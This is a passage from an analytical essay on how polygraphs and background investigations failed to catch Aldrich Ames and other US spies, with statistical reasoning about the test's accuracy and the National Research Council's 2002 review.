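Sullivan wrote in his memoir that the polygraph is only as good as its examiner and "more art than science", according to ASIS International's review, *Gatekeeper* (2008). This weakens the distinction between examiner error and test error. A researcher may want to know how accurate the method is with an ideal examiner, but the CIA had to rely on the examiners it had, who were testing their own colleagues and had a backlog to clear. If ordinary examiners often set the wrong atmosphere, the resulting errors count against the test's accuracy.

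### Whether the test could have worked

In a letter from prison, Ames (2000) called the polygraph "junk science" and said that interrogators used it mainly to frighten people into confessing. He thought officials valued it because they could blame a supposedly objective test when they trusted the wrong person. He also compared examiners to psychics who practise "cold reading". The examiner hints at a possible problem with an answer and asks the examinee to help clear it up. Something similar happened in 1986, when the examiner brought up the reaction and Ames offered an explanation.

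Ames had an obvious interest in ridiculing the agency that caught him, and he could not learn from passing the test himself how it worked on other people. But he also knew the test from the CIA's side. Sullivan says he tested two of Ames's agents and identified both as double agents. So although the KGB had not trained Ames, he knew more about polygraph examinations than most people who take them.

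The CIA Inspector General did not go nearly so far. He found weaknesses in how the CIA had used the polygraph, but found it hard to conclude that the techniques themselves were inadequate, because the main failure seemed to be that offices had not shared what they knew about Ames. That explanation is reasonable for the 1991 test but weaker for the 1986 one, which took place more than three years before the CIA began to look into Ames's finances. The missing reports on Chuvakhin might have helped the examiner in 1986, but the test is supposed to find spies whom nobody yet suspects.

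Ames's results are also weak evidence that the test is useless. Each examination can be treated as two rounds of questions, in which he reacted in the first and not in the second. If 80 percent of spies react in any one round, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent for one examination and about 2.6 percent for two in a row. If the test is no better than a coin toss, the chances are 25 percent and about 6.3 percent. Ames's record is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the test is worthless as it is if the test is fairly good. Even this ratio overstates the case against the polygraph, since the inquiries studied Ames because he had passed. If he had failed in 1986, he would be much less famous and probably an example of the polygraph's success.

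The CIA responded to the case as if its examiners had been too lenient. According to Sullivan, it reassigned two of them and added layers of quality control. Examiners became so afraid of passing another spy that they called results inconclusive whenever they could, and one manager ordered everyone back for more testing, however good their charts were. Sullivan says this made it harder for unsuitable people to get through, but only because honest people had no better chance than dishonest ones. He gives no figures, and he still believes that a properly conducted test works. But his account is what one would expect if the agency had lowered its threshold for suspicion without getting any better at telling spies from honest employees.

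### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A blind rereading could show whether Ames's charts contained signs of deception. The CIA could remove the names from his charts and mix them with those of about fifty officers who did similar work and never came under suspicion. Several outside examiners would score them all by the same fixed rules. If most examiners ranked Ames among the most deceptive, the evidence was there and the CIA explained it away. If they ranked him near the middle, either the interviews had spoiled the charts or the method does not work on people like him.

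An experiment could help separate those last two possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to lie or tell the truth, and to have a friendly or a stern examiner. The CIA examiners' explanation would be more plausible if the test worked well with stern examiners and badly with friendly ones, and much less convincing if the examiner's manner made little difference.

Researchers would have to do this in a laboratory, where they know who is lying. *Police and Laboratory Polygraphers Compared* (1996) points out that in real cases it is difficult to establish who is guilty without relying on the polygraph itself. But laboratory results might not apply to spies, because a volunteer who fails loses very little, while Ames faced prison.

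The CIA could also check how many officers reacted to the question about pitches, how they explained their reactions, and how many passed when the examiner asked again. That would show whether Ames's reaction in 1986 was unusual. But measuring how well the polygraph detects spies in general would require the results of other people who took the test while spying, including those who failed.

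## How the 1991 background reinvestigation cleared Ames

When Ames took his polygraph in April 1991, the CIA had known for seventeen months that he was spending far more than he earned. The Office of Security finished his background reinvestigation the same day, and it included more evidence of this overspending. He kept his clearance, and by that autumn the CIA had stopped investigating his finances.

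### The tip of November 1989

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well went to the Counterintelligence Center, the office responsible for finding spies inside the agency. She said that he had seemed short of money before he left for Rome and now seemed rich, that he had bought an expensive house in Arlington, and that he had known about the agents the CIA lost in 1985 and 1986. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, she also knew that the family of Ames's Colombian wife, Rosario, was not wealthy, but the committee does not say whether she told the investigators this.

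Ames's colleagues in Rome had already talked openly about his spending, and the security officer there had raised it with the senior CIA officer. But Ames had let people believe that his wife came from a rich family, so nobody pursued the matter or put it in his file.

The Center gave the tip to its one financial investigator. He searched public records and found that Ames had paid $540,000 for the house, with no sign of a mortgage. He also asked for government records of large currency transactions. In January 1990 the Treasury Department sent him three: a cash deposit of $13,000 in 1985, another of $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 after Ames came back from Rome. Ames kept most of his other deposits under $10,000 so that his bank would not have to report them.

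The dates of the first two deposits should have attracted more attention. The tip said that Ames had grown rich while abroad, but he made these deposits before he left, at about the time the CIA was losing its agents. The investigators did not try to establish when his finances had changed. They dismissed the idea that he had received life insurance after his mother's death in 1986, because they thought his wealth had appeared three years later.

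The inquiry then stopped because the investigator went on a two-month training course and nobody took over his work. When he returned in March, the Center sent him overseas to interview a source about a possible spy in another CIA office, and in June it sent him to Europe to assess information emerging from East German intelligence files. In August a defector said that the KGB had recruited an officer in the CIA's Soviet division in the 1970s. The CIA spent more than a year on that lead before deciding it was unreliable.

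It was reasonable to follow all these leads, since any of them might have identified the spy, but harder to justify leaving them all to one investigator. The investigator's colleagues were reluctant to ask the CIA's own finance staff and auditors for help, and even more reluctant to ask the FBI. The CIA Inspector General concluded that failing to free him for the work, or to bring in others, had delayed identifying Ames by at least two years.

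### The memorandum of 5 December 1990

In September 1990 the investigator ordered a routine credit check. It showed nothing unusual but listed the local banks where Ames had accounts. On 5 December the investigator sent a memorandum asking the Office of Security to reinvestigate Ames. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence later published a redacted version of the memorandum.

The memorandum stated that Ames had had access to several operations that the CIA later lost. It described the house with no mortgage, the expensive new kitchen, a white Jaguar worth about $49,500 and the three cash transactions. It also recorded, as a point in his favour, that he had passed a polygraph on 2 May 1986, the first test on which the CIA wrongly passed him.

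The investigator then suggested innocent explanations. Ames might have received an inheritance or insurance money when his mother died. His wife's parents had good political connections in Colombia and might have given him money. Loans from his credit union might explain the deposits.

Listing these possibilities was sensible because each could be checked in a different set of records. A loan would appear in the credit union's files, an inheritance in the public records of the county where his mother had lived, and a gift from Colombia in the accounts of the bank that received it. But the memorandum to the Office of Security requested records from only one institution, the Northwest Federal Credit Union, even though it also named a bank where Ames had deposited cash. The investigator did not know where Ames's mother had last lived, but he knew that *The Washington Post* had carried her obituary,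 which might have given her last residence.

He also asked the Office of Security to hurry. Ames had been working in the Counterintelligence Center since October, so the office that suspected him also had to find him harmless work. The investigator warned that the Center was "running out of things for him to do". But Ames already had access there to information about nearly all the double agents the United States controlled, who pretended to spy for another country while working for the Americans.

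### The credit union and the interviews

The Office of Security checked the credit union account and found nothing unusual. Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar, half its price, which made the car look less suspicious. But the loan could not explain how he had bought a house that cost eleven times as much as the car. Security officials later said they had not known they had the legal authority to ask other financial institutions for records.

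The office sent Ames his forms in January 1991, and he took until 4 March to return them. An investigator then interviewed his neighbours and many of his past and present colleagues. By 12 April she had gathered a good deal of information:

- The Soviet division did not trust Ames, and he had come to the Counterintelligence Center "under a cloud".
- In Rome he had been in frequent contact with Soviet and East European officials, more than his work fully explained.
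- He left his safe open, wrote a report on an agent at home, and often seemed to have been drinking at lunch.
- He had reportedly paid cash for a house that cost more than $500,000, and his salary did not explain how he lived. One person believed that his wife's family had money.
- One colleague did not think Ames was a spy but would not be surprised if he turned out to be one. Asked to explain, the colleague withdrew the remark because Ames did not fit the profile of a spy, but still said he did not trust him.

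The CIA Inspector General praised this investigator for her thorough work, but the people who read her report misjudged it. The security officer who assessed it decided it had no counterintelligence implications. The Center's financial investigator also read it and thought it contained nothing he didn't already know. He saw no need to interview anyone again, partly because second interviews were unusual and might have alerted Ames.

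Most of the individual remarks could have described a lazy officer with a rich wife. The financial investigator missed the report's value because he asked whether it contained anything new, when it would have been better to ask whether anyone had yet explained the money. His inquiry had begun with a tip from one employee, and now several other people were describing the same unexplained wealth. They had also told the CIA about unexplained contact with Soviet officials.

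His previous case may have made the story about Ames's wife's family more believable to him, because he had spent a year on the employee whose unexplained money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. But that employee had shown the CIA where the money came from, and nobody asked Ames to do the same.

### The Bogotá report and the pause in the inquiry

The CIA did not check whether Rosario's family was rich until July 1991, twenty months after the tip and three months after Ames had passed his polygraph. It sent an officer to Bogotá, who reported on 31 July that the family was well known, politically connected and financially stable. A family company dealt in property, imports and exports. Some years earlier the family had donated land worth several million dollars for a football field and sports arena. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the officer had very limited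 information. The CIA sent no more questions about Ames to Bogotá for over a year.

Even if everything in the report was true, it showed only that the family might have been able to buy Ames a house, not that they had given him any money. In fact, Ames was using his KGB payments to support his wife's relatives and to buy property in Colombia.

His story also changed depending on whom he told. The couple told their title insurance agent that they had bought the house with an inheritance from Rosario's family. Ames told friends that her uncle had bought it to celebrate the birth of their son. He also had a notarised letter prepared that presented the money as a gift from his mother-in-law. An investigator who had collected these accounts would have seen that they could not all be true.

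In autumn 1991 the CIA put its inquiry into Ames on hold, citing the background investigation, the Bogotá report and his polygraph pass. Members of the team looking for the spy felt that the background investigation and the polygraph together gave him "a clean bill of health".

The three reasons supported one another less than they seemed to. Ames had spread the story of the rich in-laws himself, so a colleague repeating it to an investigator was weak evidence. He had also told it to the polygraph examiner. The Bogotá report came from a different source, but it did not cover whether the family had given him money.

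The polygraph result was even weaker evidence, because Ames had passed only on a retest. In the earlier example, 16 percent of spies react and then pass a retest, but only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of honest employees do. On these figures, a result like Ames's should have made the investigators slightly more suspicious of him, but they treated it as reassuring. If 20 percent of honest employees react in any one round, the two shares are equal and the result isn't evidence either way. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that none of those who knew about the money had reviewed the transcript or tapes of the examination.

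R. James Woolsey, who became Director of Central Intelligence after these events, told the committee that the CIA had put "far too much faith" in the polygraph's ability to detect a spy and had forgotten that the test was a tool to assist interrogation. Hitz testified that the 1991 result had temporarily diverted attention from Ames. More basically, passing a polygraph could not explain where $540,000 had come from.

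Ames was still a suspect. In summer 1991 a new joint CIA-FBI team identified 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and chose 29 of them, including Ames, for closer attention. The team also planned to polygraph everyone on the longer list who still worked for the CIA and had not taken a test since 1985. Ames had taken two since then, so the plan did not cover him. In September he returned to the Soviet division for three months to run a working group on the KGB.

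### What the bank records showed in 1992

In March 1992 the CIA decided to finish the financial inquiry it had begun in 1989. Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team singled out, apparently because only he was already known to have unexplained money. This time the CIA used its powers under the Right to Financial Privacy Act to request records from his banks and credit card companies.

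The first replies arrived in June. The couple had been charging as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month to their credit cards, and the bills included foreign trips that Ames had never reported. In August a bank's records showed that hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into his accounts since 1985. The team eventually traced about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits, none of which came from his salary.

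The team then compared the dates of the deposits with the dates of his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat. The CIA's files were incomplete because Ames had stopped reporting the meetings. A search at FBI headquarters found nothing, but the FBI's Washington field office had records of many contacts that he had never officially reported. According to the Justice Department's Inspector General, Ames had made large cash deposits on the next business day after several of the meetings.

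A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. The FBI identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, a period with about 300 business days. If the deposits were unrelated to the meetings, each had about a 1 in 20 chance of falling on the business day after one, and the chance that three would all do so is about 1 in 8,000. This exaggerates the strength of the evidence if Ames also made many deposits that followed no meeting. But gifts from his wife's family would not explain why deposits came just after he had lunch with a Soviet diplomat, as KGB payments would.

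Before this, investigators could have attributed the money to family wealth, or even to drug dealing or emerald smuggling in Colombia. In October they learned that most of the wire transfers had come from an account Ames held at Credit Suisse in Zurich. The team was now fairly sure he was the spy, although some officials still thought the money might come from another crime. By mid-1993 the completed analysis showed $1,326,310 of income beyond his salary and other known sources.

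During 1993 the FBI monitored his telephone calls and searched his office, home and rubbish, and in February 1994 it arrested him.

The bank records may not have exposed Ames on their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* reported that, according to Hitz's classified report, a Russian informant had also helped. A CIA official told the newspaper that the informant's description fitted Ames so closely that the FBI knew it was him. Without it, the official said, Ames might still have been working at the CIA. The CIA could not count on finding such an informant, but it could have checked the bank records much sooner. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the records linking the deposits to the meetings were available in 1987 and 1988, before anyone had reported Ames's spending to the Center.

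### Why the CIA took so long

The people investigating Ames did not share what they knew, which was part of the problem. The Counterintelligence Center and the Office of Security had separate staffs and a history of poor communication, and the polygraph examiners never saw the background investigation. The CIA also kept the tip from the FBI until mid-1991, although a 1988 agreement required it to report such concerns promptly.

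We don't know how much earlier the FBI would have acted if the CIA had told it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought that Ames's sudden wealth and his access to the lost cases would have justified an investigation. But several FBI officials told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that these facts would not have been enough in 1991. A senior CIA manager told the same committee that he should have heard about the tip, and that a rigorous inquiry might have led to an arrest by 1992. The FBI officials and the manager had reputations to protect, and they spoke after Ames was known to be a spy.

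Better information sharing alone would not have been enough. The Center's financial investigator knew about the tip, the house, the cash transactions and the interviews, and he still did not press the inquiry. He had suggested three innocent explanations in his memorandum, and the CIA never properly tested the one about Rosario's family. The investigators found it plausible and treated it almost as if they had confirmed it.

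The investigators did not want Ames to realise that they suspected him, which made their suspicion harder to test. They had good reason to be careful, since Edward Lee Howard had fled the country in September 1985 to avoid prosecution. They arranged a routine polygraph, avoided second interviews and kept the inquiry small. Because of this caution, nobody asked Ames how he had paid for his house.

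Ames later said that questions about his spending during a reinvestigation would not have alarmed him much. He had expected someone to ask, so he had prepared the letter about a gift from his mother-in-law. If the CIA had asked, he would probably have produced it, and investigators could then have checked a specific claim, about a named person and a sum of money, against the bank's records.

They could also have requested Ames's records from the banks without speaking to him. When the CIA did this in 1992, he does not seem to have noticed. In March 1993, months after the CIA received the records, he wrote to his Russian contacts that he had "no indications that anything is wrong or suspected".

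After the arrest, Woolsey announced that all CIA employees would have to file detailed reports on their finances. He also wanted a new law or voluntary waivers to make it easier for investigators to use bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA to Require All Employees to File Financial Reports*. Ames told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that having to file such a report would have made no difference to him. A spy who already risks life in prison has little reason to fear the penalty for lying on a form, unless someone is likely to compare the form with his bank account.

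Ames admitted that any serious inquiry would have quickly exposed his cover story, but he warned that a more careful spy could hide the money better. He had planned to do so himself before he went to Rome. He hoped the KGB would move $1 million or more into a European bank, so that he could perhaps set up a company in Colombia and pretend the money belonged to his wife's family. The KGB told him it had no safe way to transfer so much at once and kept paying him in cash.

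## Spies who passed, spies who were never tested and spies the test exposed

Ames is the best-known spy to have passed a polygraph. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), also passed. The FBI never tested Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in its history. Harold Nicholson of the CIA did so badly on his polygraph tests in 1995 that investigators looked into his travel and bank accounts, and the FBI arrested him about a year later. The CIA and the FBI also put a lot of work into investigating officers who turned out to be innocent.

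### Ana Montes and the Cuban double agents

Montes spied for Cuba for sixteen years while she worked for US military intelligence. The *Miami Herald* article *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once* (Johnson, 2002) reported that she had taken at least one polygraph as a DIA analyst. Her lawyer, Plato Cacheris, said that she passed. That result alone doesn't show whether she controlled her reactions, reacted but talked the examiner round as Ames did, or never reacted at all.

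After Montes confessed, the government planned to polygraph her again to check whether she was being honest in her debriefings. This made some sense, because her questioners could now ask about particular meetings and documents and compare her answers with other evidence. But she had already passed one test while lying, so a second pass would mean little without that other evidence.

The CIA had also misjudged many of its own agents in Cuba. In 1987 a Cuban intelligence officer, Florentino Aspillaga, defected and revealed that about four dozen of the CIA's recruits had been working for Havana and feeding the agency false information, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. Cuban state television then broadcast a documentary about 27 of them, showing their CIA radios and cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*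 covered a press conference by ten people who said they were Cuban agents. One of them, Dulce Maria Santiesteban, said the CIA had recruited her in Spain in 1976. The Cuban government might have exaggerated to embarrass the CIA, but Aspillaga, who had just fled that government, described the same deception.

The CIA began using the polygraph to check its foreign agents in the early 1950s, so it had presumably tested and passed some of these Cubans. It had caught other double agents with the polygraph. Sullivan says examiners uncovered a large Chinese-controlled operation during the Korean War. In 1979 an examiner caught a Czech double agent who had worked with the FBI for four years and had been trained to beat the test.

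Sullivan adds that Czech intelligence was the only service giving its agents such training at the time. He may be right, but the CIA would mostly have learned about this kind of training from agents it had caught. In 1979 it did not yet know that its Cuban agents were double agents, let alone how Cuban intelligence had prepared them.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. He sold secrets to Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991, and from 1999 to 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them. Two official inquiries examined how he avoided detection. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) drew on more than 200 interviews. William Webster, who had earlier led both the FBI and the CIA, headed the Commission for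 Review of FBI Security Programs, which produced *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). Investigators from both inquiries questioned Hanssen.

In 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph and never asked him for a detailed account of his finances. It began to polygraph job applicants in 1994 but exempted agents already on staff. After Ames's arrest that year, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random tests of serving employees. Senior management refused, largely because it worried about false positives.

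The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen once, in 1996. Contractors, most of them retired FBI agents, carried out the interviews for such reinvestigations using a checklist called CARLABFAD. The letters stand for nine topics, from character and associates to alcohol and drugs. Some contractors simply asked serving agents whether a colleague was "CARLABFAD". The contractors did not see the employee's personnel file, security file or credit report, and they mostly spoke to people the employee had suggested.

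Even so, several people said things about Hanssen that deserved another question:

- A supervisor said he was in the "doghouse" with an assistant director over an issue related to a foreign intelligence service.
- Someone mentioned that he was friends with a Soviet defector.
- Two people said his children were at college on scholarships, another said his wife's wealthy family helped out, and a fourth said he had money troubles.

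The investigator didn't ask what the trouble with the assistant director was about. Nobody tried to find out which account of the money was true. A security officer also interviewed Hanssen, but not about foreign contacts or finances.

The CIA had also believed that Ames's money came from his wife's rich relatives. By 1996 it had learned how much damage an unchecked story like this could do, but the FBI was still not checking such stories.

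A more careful investigation in 1996 might still have missed Hanssen, because he was not spying that year. His mother gave him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, so an investigator who looked only at his recent income might have found an innocent source. The incriminating deposits dated from the late 1980s, when Hanssen put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. If the FBI had reinvestigated him every five years from 1976, it would have checked him in 1981, 1986 and 1991, all years in which he spied.

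The FBI had other chances to notice Hanssen. In August 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other worries to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. No rule required the supervisor to pass the report on, and no FBI office was responsible for collecting such reports.

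Hanssen also broke into colleagues' computers in the early 1990s and avoided trouble by presenting the break-ins as a demonstration of poor security. Some years later FBI technicians found password-breaking software on his computer. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI accepted this. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file.

The clearest evidence was in the FBI's own case database. Hanssen repeatedly searched it for his name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to check that nobody was investigating him. The system could record such searches, but the FBI looked at the records only after someone had made an allegation. An honest agent might well get nervous when an examiner asks about espionage, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for checking whether the FBI knows about a particular hiding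 place in a park.

Nobody knows whether a polygraph would have caught Hanssen. The Inspector General's summary says that, because he never took one, he did not have to face what would happen "when he failed" questions about spying. This assumes he would have failed, but Ames and Montes both passed.

The summary has better evidence on deterrence. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. When asked which security measure would have deterred him most, he chose meaningful financial disclosure. He told the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs that only a complete investigation of his finances and bank deposits could have exposed him.

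Ames, by contrast, did not think a financial report would have deterred him. Both men were guessing, after their arrests, about what they would have done years earlier.

The FBI finally identified Hanssen in late 2000, when it received information that he was a Russian spy. It arrested him in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire.

### Harold Nicholson's tests in 1995

Nicholson had worked for the CIA since 1980. In October 1995 he took two polygraph examinations as part of a routine security update. A computer analysis gave a 0.97 probability of deception on questions about hidden involvement and unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service. In a third examination that December, similar questions produced a figure of 0.88. (These figures are not the chance that he was a spy, which also depends on how rare spies are.)

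The examiner in December noticed Nicholson taking deep breaths when he answered the comparison questions. This is a simple countermeasure, because a large response to the comparison questions makes the responses to the espionage questions look small. Nicholson stopped when the examiner warned him.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy*, the FBI said these polygraph tests first brought Nicholson under suspicion. Investigators then went through his travel and financial records and found that he repeatedly came into money soon after foreign trips. On 30 June 1994, for example, he wired $12,000 into his savings account, a day after his last authorised meeting with Russian intelligence officers in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA and FBI's *Joint CIA-FBI Press Release on Arrest of Harold James Nicholson* (1996) put his unexplained deposits at $120,000.

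The FBI arrested him on 16 November 1996, thirteen months after the first test and less than two and a half years after that first suspicious payment. Ames spied for almost nine years before his arrest, although he had left the same kinds of evidence on his polygraph charts and in his bank accounts.

The Director of Central Intelligence, John Deutch, said Nicholson's arrest showed that the reforms after Ames "work as designed". The reforms that the CIA and FBI listed were mostly about cooperation between the two agencies. For instance, a senior FBI official now ran the CIA's counterespionage group, and the CIA had to tell the FBI at once about any sign that secrets had leaked. None of the listed reforms changed the polygraph. They probably helped investigators look into Nicholson properly after his polygraph tests gave them a reason to do so.

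Nicholson's polygraph results alone could not have settled the case, because the CIA's stricter testing after Ames's arrest had left several hundred employees with unresolved results. Nicholson stood out from those employees because of his bank accounts and travel.

He had apparently also been studying the test. When the FBI searched his notebook computer in August 1996, it found notes about his own polygraph examinations and a summary of a debriefing of Ames. Both would have been useful to a foreign service preparing future spies.

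### Confessions, and the case of Edward Lee Howard

Other spies confessed during an examination. In 1977 a CIA employee taking a routine retest admitted passing classified information to a member of a foreign intelligence service. Sullivan says she was the first CIA employee to admit espionage during a polygraph. The CIA let her retire over the FBI's protests, and nobody has published her name. In 1985 Sharon Scranage confessed to spying for Ghana and went to prison.

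Both women were spies, and the routine tests exposed them. But Scranage confessed only after five days of testing and interrogation, so her case is better evidence about prolonged questioning than about whether the charts can identify a liar. A spy who admitted nothing during those five days would not appear on Sullivan's list.

Howard's case is harder to classify. The CIA hired him in 1981 and, to prepare him for a posting to Moscow, told him about some of its operations and sources there. During a polygraph examination in 1983, he made damaging admissions, which Sullivan says concerned drug use and criminal activity. The CIA dismissed him abruptly.

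He was not yet a spy. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he grew more bitter over the following year and decided in late 1984 to take revenge by betraying CIA operations. He probably met the KGB in January 1985. The polygraph session had correctly shown that he was unsuitable, but the CIA had already given him the secrets, and firing him gave him a motive to sell them.

By 1988 the CIA had concluded that it lost sixteen recruited agents in 1985 and 1986. Howard certainly knew about three of them and might have known about seven more. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the case, found that senior CIA officers had continued to misread or ignore signs that Howard was a serious problem. The board partly blamed their inability to imagine that a fellow officer might spy.

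If the CIA had tested Howard thoroughly before it told him about Moscow, it could have dismissed him over the same admissions with very little harm to itself. Once he knew the sources' identities, the agency needed a plan for what to do after it dismissed him.

### Officers who came under suspicion by mistake

In 1988 the CIA investigated an officer who had unexplained money. It found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance but still removed the officer from sensitive operations, perhaps because of damaging admissions the officer had made in earlier polygraph examinations. None of those admissions was about security as such. For a year, the inquiry occupied the only investigator assigned to the lost agents, while Ames went on spying in Rome.

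The FBI made a similar mistake on a larger scale in the 1990s, while looking for a Russian spy who was reportedly even more damaging than Ames. It decided early on that the spy worked for the CIA, and it settled on a CIA officer, Brian Kelley. The spy was actually Hanssen. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, whose summary does not name Kelley, thought he was an understandable suspect at first. But the FBI became more certain that he was the spy even though a long investigation found no conclusive evidence against him.

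Part of the reason was that his behavior sometimes looked suspicious. The investigators also believed they had picked him by an objective, scientific process, which made it harder for them to admit the process had gone wrong. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a spy, although several senior FBI managers had serious doubts. The FBI later exonerated him.

This false positive also helped the real spy. The FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search until it received the information about Hanssen in late 2000. In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's database and found the suspect's name within a day. He decided to warn the KGB and "save" the man. The Inspector General treats this discovery and debt as the two reasons Hanssen went back to spying that year.

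The several hundred CIA employees with unresolved polygraph results received less attention, but they were a much larger group. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs says that some of their cases stayed open for years and held up postings and promotions. Colleagues called these officers "ghosts". Investigators eventually closed all but a few of the cases as unrelated to counterintelligence.

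### Why these cases do not give an error rate

These cases prove that a spy can pass a polygraph and that a bad result can lead investigators to a spy. Counting the cases of each kind would not show how often the test misses spies, because nobody knows how many people have taken it while spying.

The most obvious gap is the spies nobody has caught. The Commission counted eighty federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, and pointed out that such figures leave out espionage never detected or reported. If an agency tests all its staff, an undetected spy who has worked there for years has probably passed at least once, so leaving out these cases makes the polygraph look better than it is.

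Other gaps in the public record make the polygraph look worse. Congress holds hearings and inspectors general write reports when a spy passes a test and then does enormous damage, but an agency may deal quietly with a spy who confesses during a routine test, as the CIA did in 1977.

A made-up example shows how little a public list of cases can reveal. Suppose twenty spies take a polygraph at each of two agencies. Sixteen fail at the first agency and four fail at the second. At each agency, three of the failures become public, and investigators later catch three of the spies who passed. A newspaper reader would see three spies exposed by the test and three who beat it at both agencies, even though the test's sensitivity is 80 percent at the first and 20 percent at the second.

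Lists of successes have the same problem. SECOM, a security committee of the US intelligence agencies, compiled a report of cases in which the polygraph had turned up valuable information. According to the accompanying memo, the report does not deal with scientific reliability, and its sole objective is to demonstrate that testing is effective. The committee was not looking for failures, so its report can show that the polygraph has been useful but not how often it fails.

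No list includes the people whom vetting deterred. Some may have decided not to apply to the CIA because they would have to take a polygraph, and Sullivan says many employees told him they had avoided misconduct because they might be tested. If so, vetting worked without leaving a record. But not everyone who stays honest does so because of the polygraph. As far as anyone knows, nearly all the FBI agents of Hanssen's generation were loyal, and most of them had never taken a polygraph.

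Only tests of people who were already spying can show whether the polygraph detects espionage. Ames wasn't yet a spy when he passed in 1962, so that pass was not a miss. Howard was not a spy in 1983 either, so his admissions don't show that the test can detect espionage. Hanssen is often cited as an argument for using the test more, but he never took it, so his case is not evidence about its accuracy either way.

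The Cuban double agents might be the most useful group for a researcher. Aspillaga knew about them because he worked for Cuban intelligence, so his list did not depend on whether the CIA had polygraphed them or what the charts showed. If the CIA published how many of the four dozen it had tested, and how many of those had passed, researchers could estimate roughly how well the test worked on them. The estimate would be rough because the list might leave out double agents whom the CIA had caught and dropped earlier. Foreign agents with an intelligence service behind them may also be better at passing than an employee who starts spying alone.

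## What the National Academies found about polygraph accuracy

Unlike a list of caught spies, an experiment can show how often the polygraph misses a liar, because the researchers know who is lying. By 2001 researchers had produced nearly two hundred studies of the polygraph's accuracy, but people still disagreed about what they showed. The American Polygraph Association, the largest organisation of examiners, put average accuracy at between 80 and 98 percent in research published since 1980. The National Research Council noted that others called the same research "junk science".

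The US Department of Energy had a practical reason to want an answer. In 1999, amid fears of spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories and the investigation of Wen Ho Lee, Congress required polygraph tests for about 1,300 of the department's employees in sensitive positions. A year later it added several thousand more. The department then asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, to review the research on the polygraph, in particular for screening staff. The campaign page *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review* gives the cost as $860,000 and says that the work began in January 2001 and that the report came out in October 2002. (The printed book is dated 2003.)

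The department paid for a review of a test it was using, so it had an interest in a favourable result, but it didn't get one. Stephen Fienberg, a statistician, chaired the committee, and none of its members had done polygraph research. According to the Council, both Charles Honts, who defends the test, and William Iacono, who opposes it, addressed the committee. The outside reviewers of the draft, who weren't asked to endorse its conclusions, included Gershon Ben-Shakhar, another critic; John Kircher, who has argued for the test alongside Honts; and James Woolsey, who ran the CIA when the FBI arrested Ames.

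### How the committee chose its evidence

The National Research Council committee found 217 reports of 194 separate studies. To qualify, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, include both deceptive and truthful people, and provide enough data to calculate accuracy. The researchers needed a way other than the polygraph to establish who was lying, and whoever scored the charts could not know who that was. Experiments also needed a fair way of deciding who would lie.

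Only 57 studies met these standards and had usable results, and most of those were weak. Two committee members graded each study from 1 (best) to 5 for the soundness of its methods, and only 18 percent averaged 2 or better. Only 9 percent scored that well for importance to the field, a grade that took into account how closely an experiment resembled real testing. The Council thought few of the studies were good enough to win funding from the main US science agencies.

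All 57 studies were about specific incidents. Most were mock-crime experiments, in which researchers tell some volunteers to commit a staged crime, such as a theft, and then deny it. Four came a little closer to screening because the examiner asked general questions after the mock crime. But even in those, the deceptive volunteers had one recent act to lie about, and they knew exactly what it was.

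The committee decided against combining the results into a single estimate because the studies differed too much and few were closely related to security screening. The committee gave little weight to the extreme results and concentrated on the middle half of the results.

### The accuracy index

To compare studies that used different thresholds, the committee calculated an accuracy index, written A. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceiver scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. Random guessing gives an index of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

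Suppose three deceivers score 9, 6 and 3 on a test, and three truthful people score 5, 2 and 1. Of the nine possible pairs of a deceiver and a truthful person, the deceiver has the higher score in eight. The exception is the pair in which the deceiver scored 3 and the truthful person scored 5. The index is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

The examiner still has to choose a threshold. If everyone who scores above 5 fails, the examiner catches two of the three deceivers and accuses no truthful person. If the threshold is 2, the examiner catches all three deceivers but also accuses one truthful person. The index is the same at both thresholds because it measures only how well the scores separate the two groups.

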